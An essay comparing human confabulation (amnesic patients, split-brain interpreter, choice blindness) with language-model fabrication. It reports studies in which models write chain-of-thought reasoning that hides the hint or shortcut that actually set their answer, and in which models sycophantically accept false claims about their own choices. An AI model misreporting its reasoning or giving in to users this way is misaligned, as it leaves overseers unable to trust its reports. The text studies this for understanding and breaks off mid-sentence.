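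Not all plausible confabulations are habits, though. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient called MG told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to be admitted to the neurology department, and the radiologist suspected nothing. There is no sign that MG had ever done such a thing. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the damaged system infers the most plausible explanation of the patient's situation. That may be right, but a theory that allows both habits and plausible inferences is much harder to prove wrong.

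The case of TA is the clearest support for separating the two kinds of awareness. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes this patient, who developed lasting amnesia and confabulation after an aneurysm burst. TA confabulated about personal memories, the current time and place, and personal plans, but not about general knowledge, even when the questions concerned the future of the world at large. Schnider's filter could explain the confusion about time and place, but Dalla Barba's theory predicts the clear difference between personal and impersonal questions.

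Other patients have confabulated about impersonal facts too. Two of A.R.'s five confabulations in the interview concerned general knowledge, and only two were habits. Moscovitch and Melo's patients confabulated about history. Strategic retrieval could also explain TA, because recalling last Tuesday takes much more searching than recalling that Paris is the capital of France. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to match personal and impersonal questions for difficulty, which is hard when patients differ so much in what they once knew.

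The theories also differ on anatomy. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus. Damage elsewhere can distort it, but complete destruction of the hippocampus on both sides abolishes it, and such patients should be amnesic without confabulating. They accept that a confabulating patient with no working hippocampus would refute their theory. Schnider says that even extensive hippocampal damage doesn't protect against confabulation, and one of his cases is a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched for her files because she believed she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that, in the published study of her case, the inflammation was marked in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right. On that description, her case doesn't refute their theory, but it gives it little support.

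### Whether patients believe what they wish

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues noticed that confabulations often make a patient's life sound better than it is. They proposed that motives affect which memories an injured person recalls and accepts. A patient who would rather be at work than in hospital might be less inclined to reject a memory of being at work. This proposal could add to the checking view rather than compete with it, since the damage could explain why patients accept false memories and their wishes could explain which ones they accept.

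Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasantness affects Schnider's filter. They recorded the brain activity of nineteen healthy adults doing the two-run picture task with 120 pleasant and 120 neutral photographs. If the filter is weaker for pleasant material, the suppression signal should have been weaker for pleasant pictures in the second run, and people should have wrongly reported more of them as repeats. The pleasant pictures produced a different brain response overall, but the suppression signal, which appeared at about 250 to 380 milliseconds, didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. People correctly rejected 96.2% of pleasant pictures and 96.7% of neutral ones on their first appearance in the second run.

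The experiment is evidence against the idea that a healthy filter lets pleasant material through more easily, but it is much weaker evidence against Fotopoulou's account. A photograph of a nice landscape isn't something a person badly wants to be true. The participants' filters also worked almost perfectly, which left little room for a bias to show, and nineteen people is a small group for establishing that an effect is absent.

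The content of confabulations is better evidence of whether wishes drive them, but it is mixed. Schnider's patients mostly believed they had chores and business meetings. Dalla Barba and La Corte mention confabulations with dark content, and A.G. told his doctors that his wife was drugging him at night so that she could see a lover. His wife did file for divorce soon after his illness began, so that story, too, may have had some basis in his life. Belli and colleagues considered calling it a delusion before settling on confabulation. Wishes probably shape some confabulations, but they can't explain confabulation in general.

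### Telling what one perceived from what one imagined

The clinical theories are mostly about when something happened, or whether it still applies. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell the memory of an event from the memory of a thought, an ability they called reality monitoring. They argued that memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from a memory's qualities.

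Memories of things seen or heard usually contain more sensory detail and more about the setting than memories of things imagined, which contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. If you remember the colour of a friend's coat and the noise of the café, you probably did meet her, but if you mostly remember working out what to say to her, you may only have planned to. People also use general knowledge to tell the two apart. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of someone who remembers a flying pig and concludes that they must have imagined it, because pigs can't fly.

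Because this is inference, it goes wrong in predictable ways. People can mistake a vivid daydream for a real event. An idea that came without effort leaves little trace of mental work, so people may later think they heard it from someone else. One explanation of why students in the word-list experiments remembered hearing *sleep* is that the word came to mind so easily that they had no sign of having supplied it themselves.

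Psychologists often measure reality monitoring with familiar word pairs. In the version described in *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, people see either a complete pair, such as "Bacon and Eggs", or a pair with only the first letter of the second word, which they complete themselves. Later they see the first word alone and say whether they saw or imagined the second. People do well above chance but make many mistakes, and with these materials they mistake imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. *Monitoring what is real* reports that healthy people judged the source more accurately when they had said the words aloud than when they had only thought them, which makes sense if speaking adds details to remember.

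Johnson proposed that confabulators have lost this ability, but the clinical evidence for this is weak. When she and her colleagues compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but didn't confabulate, all of them were similarly bad at identifying sources. Poor reality monitoring may therefore contribute to confabulation without being enough to cause it. Schnider thinks his filter acts before reality monitoring. On his account, the brain stores each passing thought again, marked as real or as fantasy, and if the filter fails, the thought is stored as though it had happened. He notes that confabulating patients sometimes remember living through events they had only talked about.

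### A word-pair test for language models

A language model in a conversation faces a simple version of the same problem. If it confuses the user's words with its own, it may treat its own earlier mistake as something the user told it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted the word-pair task to test how well six openly available models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families could tell their own words from the user's. The pairs came from the kind of word lists that produce false memories of the word *sleep*.

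In each trial, the model was asked either to copy the second word of a pair or to supply a partner for a single word. It then rated how closely the two words were related, said whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and gave its confidence from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, where the question about the source came within the same trial, all six models identified their own words correctly every time.

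That is less impressive than it sounds, because the word was still in the model's context, a few lines back at most. Some models also tended to label words as their own. In one version of the experiment, the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, correctly identified the source of only 47.9% of the words supplied to it, and so labelled about half of them as its own. A model that too often attributes words to itself will score well on the words it did produce, whether or not it can distinguish them from supplied ones.

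Some models also wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63.2% of the relevant trials when it had to do all four tasks in a single reply. If it then called the word its own, it was in a sense right. Ranjan and colleagues found that these copying failures were the strongest predictor of apparent source errors in the first experiment. When they excluded these trials, most models did very well on supplied words too.

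The second experiment added a delay. Each model worked through a block of ten or twenty pairs before the researchers asked where each second word had come from. They ran 200 conversations for every combination of model, block length and feedback. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own, which is worse than guessing.

The two figures are easier to understand together. A model that was wrong about 61.5% of its own words called those words supplied. So the models answered "supplied" for about 76% of the supplied words and about 62% of their own. Most of what looks like a better memory for supplied words is a habit of answering "supplied". Psychologists separate the ability to discriminate from such habits with a measure called $d'$:

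$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of the model's own words that it correctly identifies as its own, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it wrongly identifies as its own, and $z$ converts each proportion into a distance on a bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the model cannot tell the sources apart. A model that was right about 84% of both kinds of words would have a $d'$ of about 2. Without feedback, most of the models were close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.01 for the shorter block and 1.62 for the longer one.

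Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words as consistent with Johnson and Raye, since supplied material should contain more external detail. The values near zero make that hard to accept, because models that used such detail would have told the two kinds of words apart better. The models may resemble people, who also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, only in the direction of their bias.

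In half the conversations, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. This feedback removed most of the bias, and accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word, but average accuracy across the two kinds was no higher than without feedback. Triviño's patients improved when therapists corrected them, but telling the models only whether they were right helped little on average and sometimes made them worse. Gemma 3 12B began to get its answers systematically backwards, with a $d'$ of −0.95 for the shorter block. The models also made more copying errors with feedback.

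Feedback also made the models' confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Without feedback, they were very slightly more confident when they were right, by 0.06 points on the six-point scale. With feedback, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong, by the same amount. Llama 3.3 became more accurate on the shorter block with feedback, as its $d'$ rose from 2.01 to 2.28. But if you picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher confidence only about a third of the time, counting ties as half, so you would have done better to trust its less confident answers. People had a similar problem in the human study that supplied the word pairs, where participants were as sure of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones.

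These results come from small models by current standards, and the best of the six did far better than the others. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Llama 4, the largest, did about as well as much smaller models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how much of a model is active at once, since Llama 4 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, but a single model of that type can't establish this. They also ran the models in Ollama with its default limit on text length, which has often been only a few thousand tokens. If some of the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the models would have lost the text the questions were about, and no check could have helped them.

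Even a perfect score on the word-pair test would answer only part of the question about fabrication. Chat software labels each turn as the user's or the model's, so a model can read the source of a word from the conversation. In a related test, Anthropic researchers inserted words into a model's response and asked whether it had meant them. The model's weights contain no such labels for what it learned in training. GPT-4.1 wrote both the genuine Swin Transformer reference and the invented marketing one, so both would count as the model's own in the word-pair test. To avoid writing the invented reference, a model would need to distinguish genuine from invented material in its own output. The circuit in Claude that declines questions about unfamiliar names is closer to that kind of check than the word-pair test is.

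## The view that explanations of one's own behaviour are made up afterwards

HW was wrong about what had happened in his life. People with good memories can still be wrong about why they did something, if the cause never reached the part of the mind that produces speech. On this view, someone asked why they did something looks at what they did, works out a reason that would make sense of it, and sincerely reports it as the real one. A language model might do much the same when it explains its own answers, since its training text is full of people explaining theirs.

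### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Split-brain patients are people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, to keep seizures from spreading. Afterwards, researchers can show something to one hemisphere alone. While the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, a picture on one side of the dot goes to the hemisphere on the opposite side. The picture disappears after little more than a tenth of a second, before the patient can look straight at it. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left one can produce speech. If a picture of a spoon appears on the left, a patient will typically say that they saw nothing, then pick out a spoon with the left hand.

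In the late 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux wondered how patients would explain such left-hand choices. Gazzaniga describes their best-known test in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They flashed a chicken claw on the right of the screen and a snow scene on the left, so that the patient's left hemisphere received only the claw and his right hemisphere only the snow. He then chose matching pictures from a set of cards. His right hand correctly pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand correctly pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow.

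They then asked him why he had chosen those cards. He replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", according to a caption by Gazzaniga that The Planetary Society reproduces. In the version that *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes, he began with "Oh, that's simple." An accurate answer about the shovel would have been that he didn't know, because nothing about snow had reached the hemisphere that produces his speech.

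The patient's explanation about shovels was sensible, but it wasn't why his left hand had moved. He seems to have put it together from what he could see and what he knew about chickens, much as HW used adoption to make sense of his children's ages. But HW had once known how long he had been married, whereas this patient's speaking hemisphere had never received the information it needed to explain the movement.

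He may not have been reporting a reason at all. Someone asked "Why the shovel?" during a matching task may simply offer a link between a shovel and a chicken. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes another kind of test, for which that reading is less plausible. Researchers flash the word "walk" to the right hemisphere, and the patient stands up and starts walking. When asked why, the patient gives a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with the word. In Gazzaniga's telling, one patient said he was going to get a Coke.

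Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the process behind these answers the interpreter. Gazzaniga believes that it is at work in everyone's left hemisphere, constantly looking for causes and order, including where there are none. He illustrates the cost with a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. A player who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead, and so end up guessing "top" on about 80% of turns and "bottom" on the rest, which makes them right only

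$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of the time. Rats learn to stick with the better option, and so does the right hemisphere of split-brain patients. The left hemisphere keeps trying to work out the sequence, and patients can always offer a theory about it.

### How divided the patients are

P.S., the patient in the chicken-claw test, was unusual because his right hemisphere could understand questions and answer them by arranging Scrabble letters, though it couldn't produce speech. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) report that he spelled "automobile race" when they asked his right hemisphere about his ideal job. Aloud, he said he would be a draftsman. They warned that he showed what can exist in a divided brain, which may not be what normally exists. Gazzaniga later added that the first three patients his group studied had been unusual too, because most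 people's right hemispheres can barely handle language.

There have never been many split-brain patients to study, and surgeons now seldom perform the full operation. A recent conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes eight adults, only six of whom have a complete cut. Patients also differ from one another and change over time. Thirteen years after his surgery, one patient, J.W., began to speak about pictures shown to his right hemisphere.

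Since 2017 researchers have also argued about how divided these patients are. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients with complete cuts and found that both could respond to things anywhere in their field of view, with either hand or in speech. That contradicts the textbook account, in which a patient can't talk about anything on the left. But neither patient could compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that a split-brain patient is a single conscious person who receives two separate streams of perception.

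Gazzaniga's side replied that the hemispheres might have learned to signal each other. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) suggest that tiny movements of the eyes or face could indicate to one hemisphere where the other has seen something. The two groups also disagree about the results. Volz and colleagues hold that the patient could report where a picture was but not what it showed, while Pinto's group reports recognition well above chance.

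Volz and colleagues also recall a split-brain patient, LB, who could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed on his left. LB said that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out", and his reaction times rose in a straight line with the size of the digit, as they should if he was counting. So split-brain patients can sometimes explain their own behaviour correctly, in LB's case presumably because he counted and spoke with the same hemisphere.

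*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers from both camps, concludes that the evidence can't yet settle whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. It also points out that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant only that they couldn't identify what was there.

The interpreter theory depends less on how many conscious minds a patient has than on whether the snow scene reached the hemisphere that produced the explanation. Pinto and colleagues don't deny that patients invent reasons. The summary of their 2017 review, reposted by MindBlog (2017), lists confabulation after left-hand actions among the five hallmarks of the syndrome. But if some patients can recognize and name pictures shown on the left, they might also be able to give the real reason for a left-hand choice. Researchers would have to run the chicken-claw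 test on those patients to find out.

Newer work supports the disconnection between the hemispheres more clearly than it supports the made-up explanations. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) tested three patients with complete cuts, who could do simple tasks within one hemisphere but failed when the tasks required both. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimetre of fibres, performed as if his corpus callosum were whole. Remaining fibres may explain some old disagreements, since earlier researchers couldn't always confirm with scans what the surgeon had cut. None of the tasks, such as naming an object held in the left hand, required patients to explain what they had done. The claim that patients readily make up reasons therefore still depends largely on a few people whom Gazzaniga and his colleagues tested decades ago.

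### Stockings and photographs

If the interpreter works in everyone, healthy people should also invent reasons when they don't know the real one. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that they do. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, all of them identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, they described nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it.

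Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They thought that people explain their choices with common-sense theories about what usually leads to such choices. An outsider with the same theories should then be able to explain those choices just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to judge a job applicant from a file whose details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee in an interview. The students' reports of what had influenced them were mostly unrelated to the actual influences, but closely matched the guesses of other students who had heard the question without seeing the file. The reports were accurate only for judgements of the applicant's intelligence, perhaps because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence.

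In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they preferred it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness.

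People are less likely to miss a swapped answer when they care about the subject. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral issues, participants caught between a third and half of the reversals. Those who missed them often defended the opposite of what they had said. In related studies, swaps shifted people's later choices and voting intentions. People can therefore come to hold a view after inventing reasons for it.

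### What critics defend

Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had claimed too much. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect of position was visible only to someone comparing many shoppers, so a single shopper, who made one choice, couldn't have observed it. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position probably wasn't the immediate cause. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair when it seemed at least as good as the last, they would often end up with the rightmost pair. But they would have chosen it by comparing quality, which is roughly what they said they had done.

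In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a more useful distinction. They held that people who think aloud during a task report fairly accurately on what they are attending to, but that people asked afterwards about causes they never attended to have nothing to report and must infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a lot about the contents of their own minds, such as what they were thinking about or what they intended.

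Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but on some trials an interviewer first guided participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice. Participants noticed about four in five swaps after the interview, compared with about one in three without it. This suggests that people can often recover something about how they chose, but don't normally try to. But the interview may have helped simply by making them look longer at the face, which would have improved their memory of the choice more than their insight into it.

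Wu's own experiment, from March 2026, offers some support to both sides. It concerns a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare two answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Fifty people each compared twenty pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

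People didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), but only 42 of their explanations for those answers used material from the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. Another 71 were too vague to trace to either answer, and the remaining 69 fitted the answer the participant had really chosen. So people who hadn't objected gave reasons for their real choice more often than for the false one. Perhaps they half remembered the answer they had picked, or never looked closely at the new page. Some must have been suspicious, because nine people who hadn't objected to any swap could describe the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

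Silent suspicion makes a large difference to whether these people were confabulating, although Wu correctly argues that it makes no difference to the training data, which record only which answer a person appears to prefer. On a strict reading, only the 42 explanations are clearly confabulations, about a fifth of all the swaps. The participants also had weak preferences to begin with, so their choices were easy to lose track of. They agreed with earlier raters' labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

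### A model's account of its own arithmetic

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found what looks like a counterpart of the chicken shed case when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, with features for patterns such as adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites this as a case in which a plausible explanation left out the shortcuts the model had used.

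This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded it for predicting correct sums, however it computed them. Its training text also contained many explanations of addition, nearly all of which describe carrying the 1. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson gave a very similar account of people, who they said explain their choices with whatever theory their culture supplies.

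The comparison with P.S. is less exact, because nothing in Claude has been surgically cut. When a model writes an explanation, its layers can still draw on the activations from when it produced the answer, so some information about how it reached that answer may be available. Claude evidently didn't use that information here, or not enough. Researchers have studied whether models ever use it, through concept injection and other methods, but the question is still open. One sum also can't show how often such mismatches occur. A model's account might be better or worse when it concerns something people rarely explain, because there is no standard story to copy.

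### Swapped choices in a conversation

Wu also tested a form of choice blindness on fifteen language models. Each model read two answers, chose one and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen it.

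The models may have done well because, as in the word-list tests, they could reread the relevant text, in this case their own earlier choice and reasons. To see how much this mattered, Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of false attributions, up from 1.5%.

That jump is striking but not typical. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and in one it fell. Six rejected almost every false attribution, whether or not the conversation included their earlier reasons. Wu's conclusion that models rely on "shallow text matching" therefore fits a few of them much better than the rest. The shorter version of the conversation also still included the letter of the model's choice, so DeepSeek-R1 apparently either didn't check it or checked it and still agreed with the user.

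Models may well accept false attributions out of politeness. In another version, the user correctly named the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering. Half of the thirteen models with usable results gave in at least 91.4% of the time, although these models had usually been able to tell what they had chosen. A model that accepts a false attribution may similarly have the right information but defer to the user, which would be a different fault from confabulation. People in such experiments may also defer to the experimenter, but not on this scale, since nobody was pressing them to change their minds.

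### A secret number that was never chosen

It is usually hard to prove that an explanation came after the fact, because the real cause might be hidden. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found a case where it can be proved. In an experiment from September 2026, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options, told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option it had picked. Both models are openly available, and researchers can read their output probabilities directly.

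The proof follows from how these models work. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the tokens it has processed:

$$s = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

The tokens up to "DONE" were the same in every game, so the state $s$ was the same too, yet the later answers were spread over all ten options. If the answer was "3" in one game and "7" in another, that difference can't have existed when the model replied "DONE", and arose only when the program sampled the answer. The model had not already chosen 7, so the statement "I chose 7" is false.

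Shkolnikov then ran the game with a real secret, stating in the text that the model's secret choice was index 8. When questioned, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on the right answer, and in a further test that asked for the item itself, both recovered it in all 160 cases. Their answers also stayed the same across repeated questions, whereas they had drifted from one question to the next when no choice was set.

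The second result serves mainly as a control, since it rules out that the models can't keep a secret or understand the question. Explanations followed the same pattern. When sampling had picked an option and the program left it in the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations and gave reasons for it, although the choice had been random. When the text had already supplied a reason, they reported that reason.

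The argument only rules out a choice that differed between games, not a general leaning towards certain numbers. It also assumes that the model wrote nothing but "DONE". A model that first writes out its reasoning where the user can't see it could include a number there, and would then have a secret to report. The case has no close parallel in people, because someone who says they have thought of a number normally has one in mind. That is also why the model's "DONE" is so easy to believe.

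### Reasoning written before the answer

Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while thinking aloud more than how they explain themselves later. Many language models now do something similar to thinking aloud by writing out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps enter the context, so the model can build on them when it answers. The written reasoning can therefore be part of the cause of the answer, unlike the story about the chicken shed.

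But a model can also write out one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer, including everything important. A common test is to add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in their prompts so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led them to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. They gave other reasons for the wrong answers, just as the shoppers had talked about the quality of the stockings.

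A later version gives the model an explicit hint, such as "the answer is C". The researchers pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the model admits using it:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that, on average, the models' reasoning mentioned something that had determined the answer only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Šekrst reports the study's figure as well under 20%, which is true of many of the individual settings but not of these averages. Barez and colleagues still rely on the two averages in their 2026 review. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

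An example in Anthropic's circuit study shows what a model did with a hint, which its silence about a hint can't reveal. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem it couldn't easily compute and suggested that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, presenting this as a step towards the answer of 4. But when the researchers traced its activations, they found that it had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to get 0.8.

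Other researchers insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on those steps. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much they relied on the written steps, and that larger, more capable models tended to rely on them less. A capable model can often solve an easy problem without writing anything, so the written steps become, in Šekrst's phrase, "a kind of press release". Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the steps themselves. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues describe models that make an error partway through and then continue with the correct value without mentioning the change, as if someone had calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 and then used 13 when adding up the sides.

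Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava caution that the hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are. A chain of thought summarises a very large computation, and a summary can leave out one influence while correctly describing others. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they don't expect a model to put every internal step into words, but a hint that changed the answer is not a minor detail. Some of the gap might also close if developers trained models to explain themselves more accurately.

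Many researchers treat a model's written steps as a true record of what it computed. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 relied on the reasoning in this way. This is safer when a model writes that it is using a hint, because it very probably is. If it doesn't mention a hint, the hint may still have affected its answer, just as position may have influenced shoppers who didn't mention it.

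## The view that the human comparison misleads

The accounts based on reconstruction, failed checking and after-the-fact explanation all compare models to people. Some philosophers think this comparison does more harm than good. HW misremembered a real marriage, but a language model has no life of its own to be wrong about. Fabrication can also be explained without neurology, since developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

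### Three ways for a metaphor to fail

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) treat "confabulation" as a metaphor and ask whether it helps people understand chatbots. They use George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor applies knowledge of a familiar subject to a less familiar one. For example, people understand "I'm a little rusty today" because they know what rust does to machines.

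On their account, a metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different. "Snakes are just big worms", for example, leaves out that a snake can kill you. It can also fail because nobody has worked out which parts of one subject match which parts of the other, as with "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar subject may itself be unclear, as with "life is hell", since people who say this usually know less about hell than about life.

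Pantsar and Fabry think "confabulation" is unclear because researchers apply it to memory patients, young children and healthy people explaining their choices, and have never agreed on a definition. Narrowing the word to false memories would make people and chatbots too different to compare, because a false memory in this sense concerns an event in the speaker's own past, and a chatbot has no such events to remember. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves in conversation with others, and they see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

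Disagreement about the definition is a weaker objection than they suggest. Neurologists disagree about confabulation too, yet Schnider's picture task separated the patients who acted on their confabulations from other amnesics without any overlap. The point about personal memories is stronger, but it would also exclude some human cases. Moscovitch and Melo's patients gave false accounts of events from before they were born, and P.S. mentioned the chicken shed to explain his choice of card. GPT-4.1's invented marketing reference is closer to those cases than to HW's confabulation about his marriage. The point about purpose is the strongest, because HW's adoption story preserved his picture of his own life and the marketing reference had no obvious purpose of that kind.

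Another approach is to give the word a technical meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Its example is a model that, when asked the same question, sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a wrong one. Researchers can measure this, but it isn't what clinicians mean by the word, since Korsakoff's patients invented a story and kept repeating it.

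Pantsar and Fabry would rather drop mental metaphors and call such output "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect". They worry that users will take the metaphor literally and think a chatbot has beliefs or feelings, which could do harm if they go to it for emotional advice. They also suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness in their products, though they offer no direct evidence for this. But "inaccurate" doesn't distinguish between an invented reference, a memorized error and an arithmetic mistake, which probably need different remedies.

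### Better than "hallucination"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, defend "confabulation" mainly as a more accurate term than "hallucination", because a language model perceives nothing. They add that "confabulation" doesn't imply consciousness.

The claim that confabulation doesn't involve consciousness is only half right. Confabulating doesn't require a strange experience, but the patient HW believed what he said. His unawareness that it was false is worth mentioning because he was capable of awareness. Nobody says that a broken thermometer confabulates, though it is also unaware that its reading is false.

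Smith and colleagues also compare a language model to the brain's left hemisphere, and a doctor who checks its output to a missing right hemisphere. Confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves a more literal and overconfident left hemisphere in control. The analogy recalls Gazzaniga's interpreter, but it fits Schnider's patients poorly, since the damage he considers decisive lies just above the eyes. The advice that doctors should check a model's output is sensible even without the analogy.

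The dispute over the word continues. In *Borrowing Carefully*, Vannacci (2026) proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in models, and again prefers the word "confabulation" for much the same reason, which still shows only that one word is better than another.

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, claim less for the comparison. They find a likeness in behaviour, since people and models both fill gaps and both produce coherent stories, but they say that the underlying mechanisms are "fundamentally different". They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes insert words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording is silent or noisy. And they don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats an error from its training text, because the model is then simply misinformed.

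The proposed parallels concern what triggers errors and what reduces them. Leading questions distort eyewitness reports, and a request to explain why vaccines cause autism can lead a model to accept a false premise. Doctors ask patients whether a memory is plausible, and developers have models check their output against documents or other models. Some of the parallels are loose. Both people and models may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Most people who make this mistake know about Noah, so they are overlooking the wrong name rather than filling a gap in their knowledge. Gap-filling also explains only some confabulation in patients, so a model that fills gaps resembles only some of those patients.

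### Why error-free text still produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain fabrication without referring to patients who confabulate. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

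Their explanation starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They assume that its training text contains no false statements at all, so that it can't be copying errors. The main step is to link writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to count a statement as valid if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

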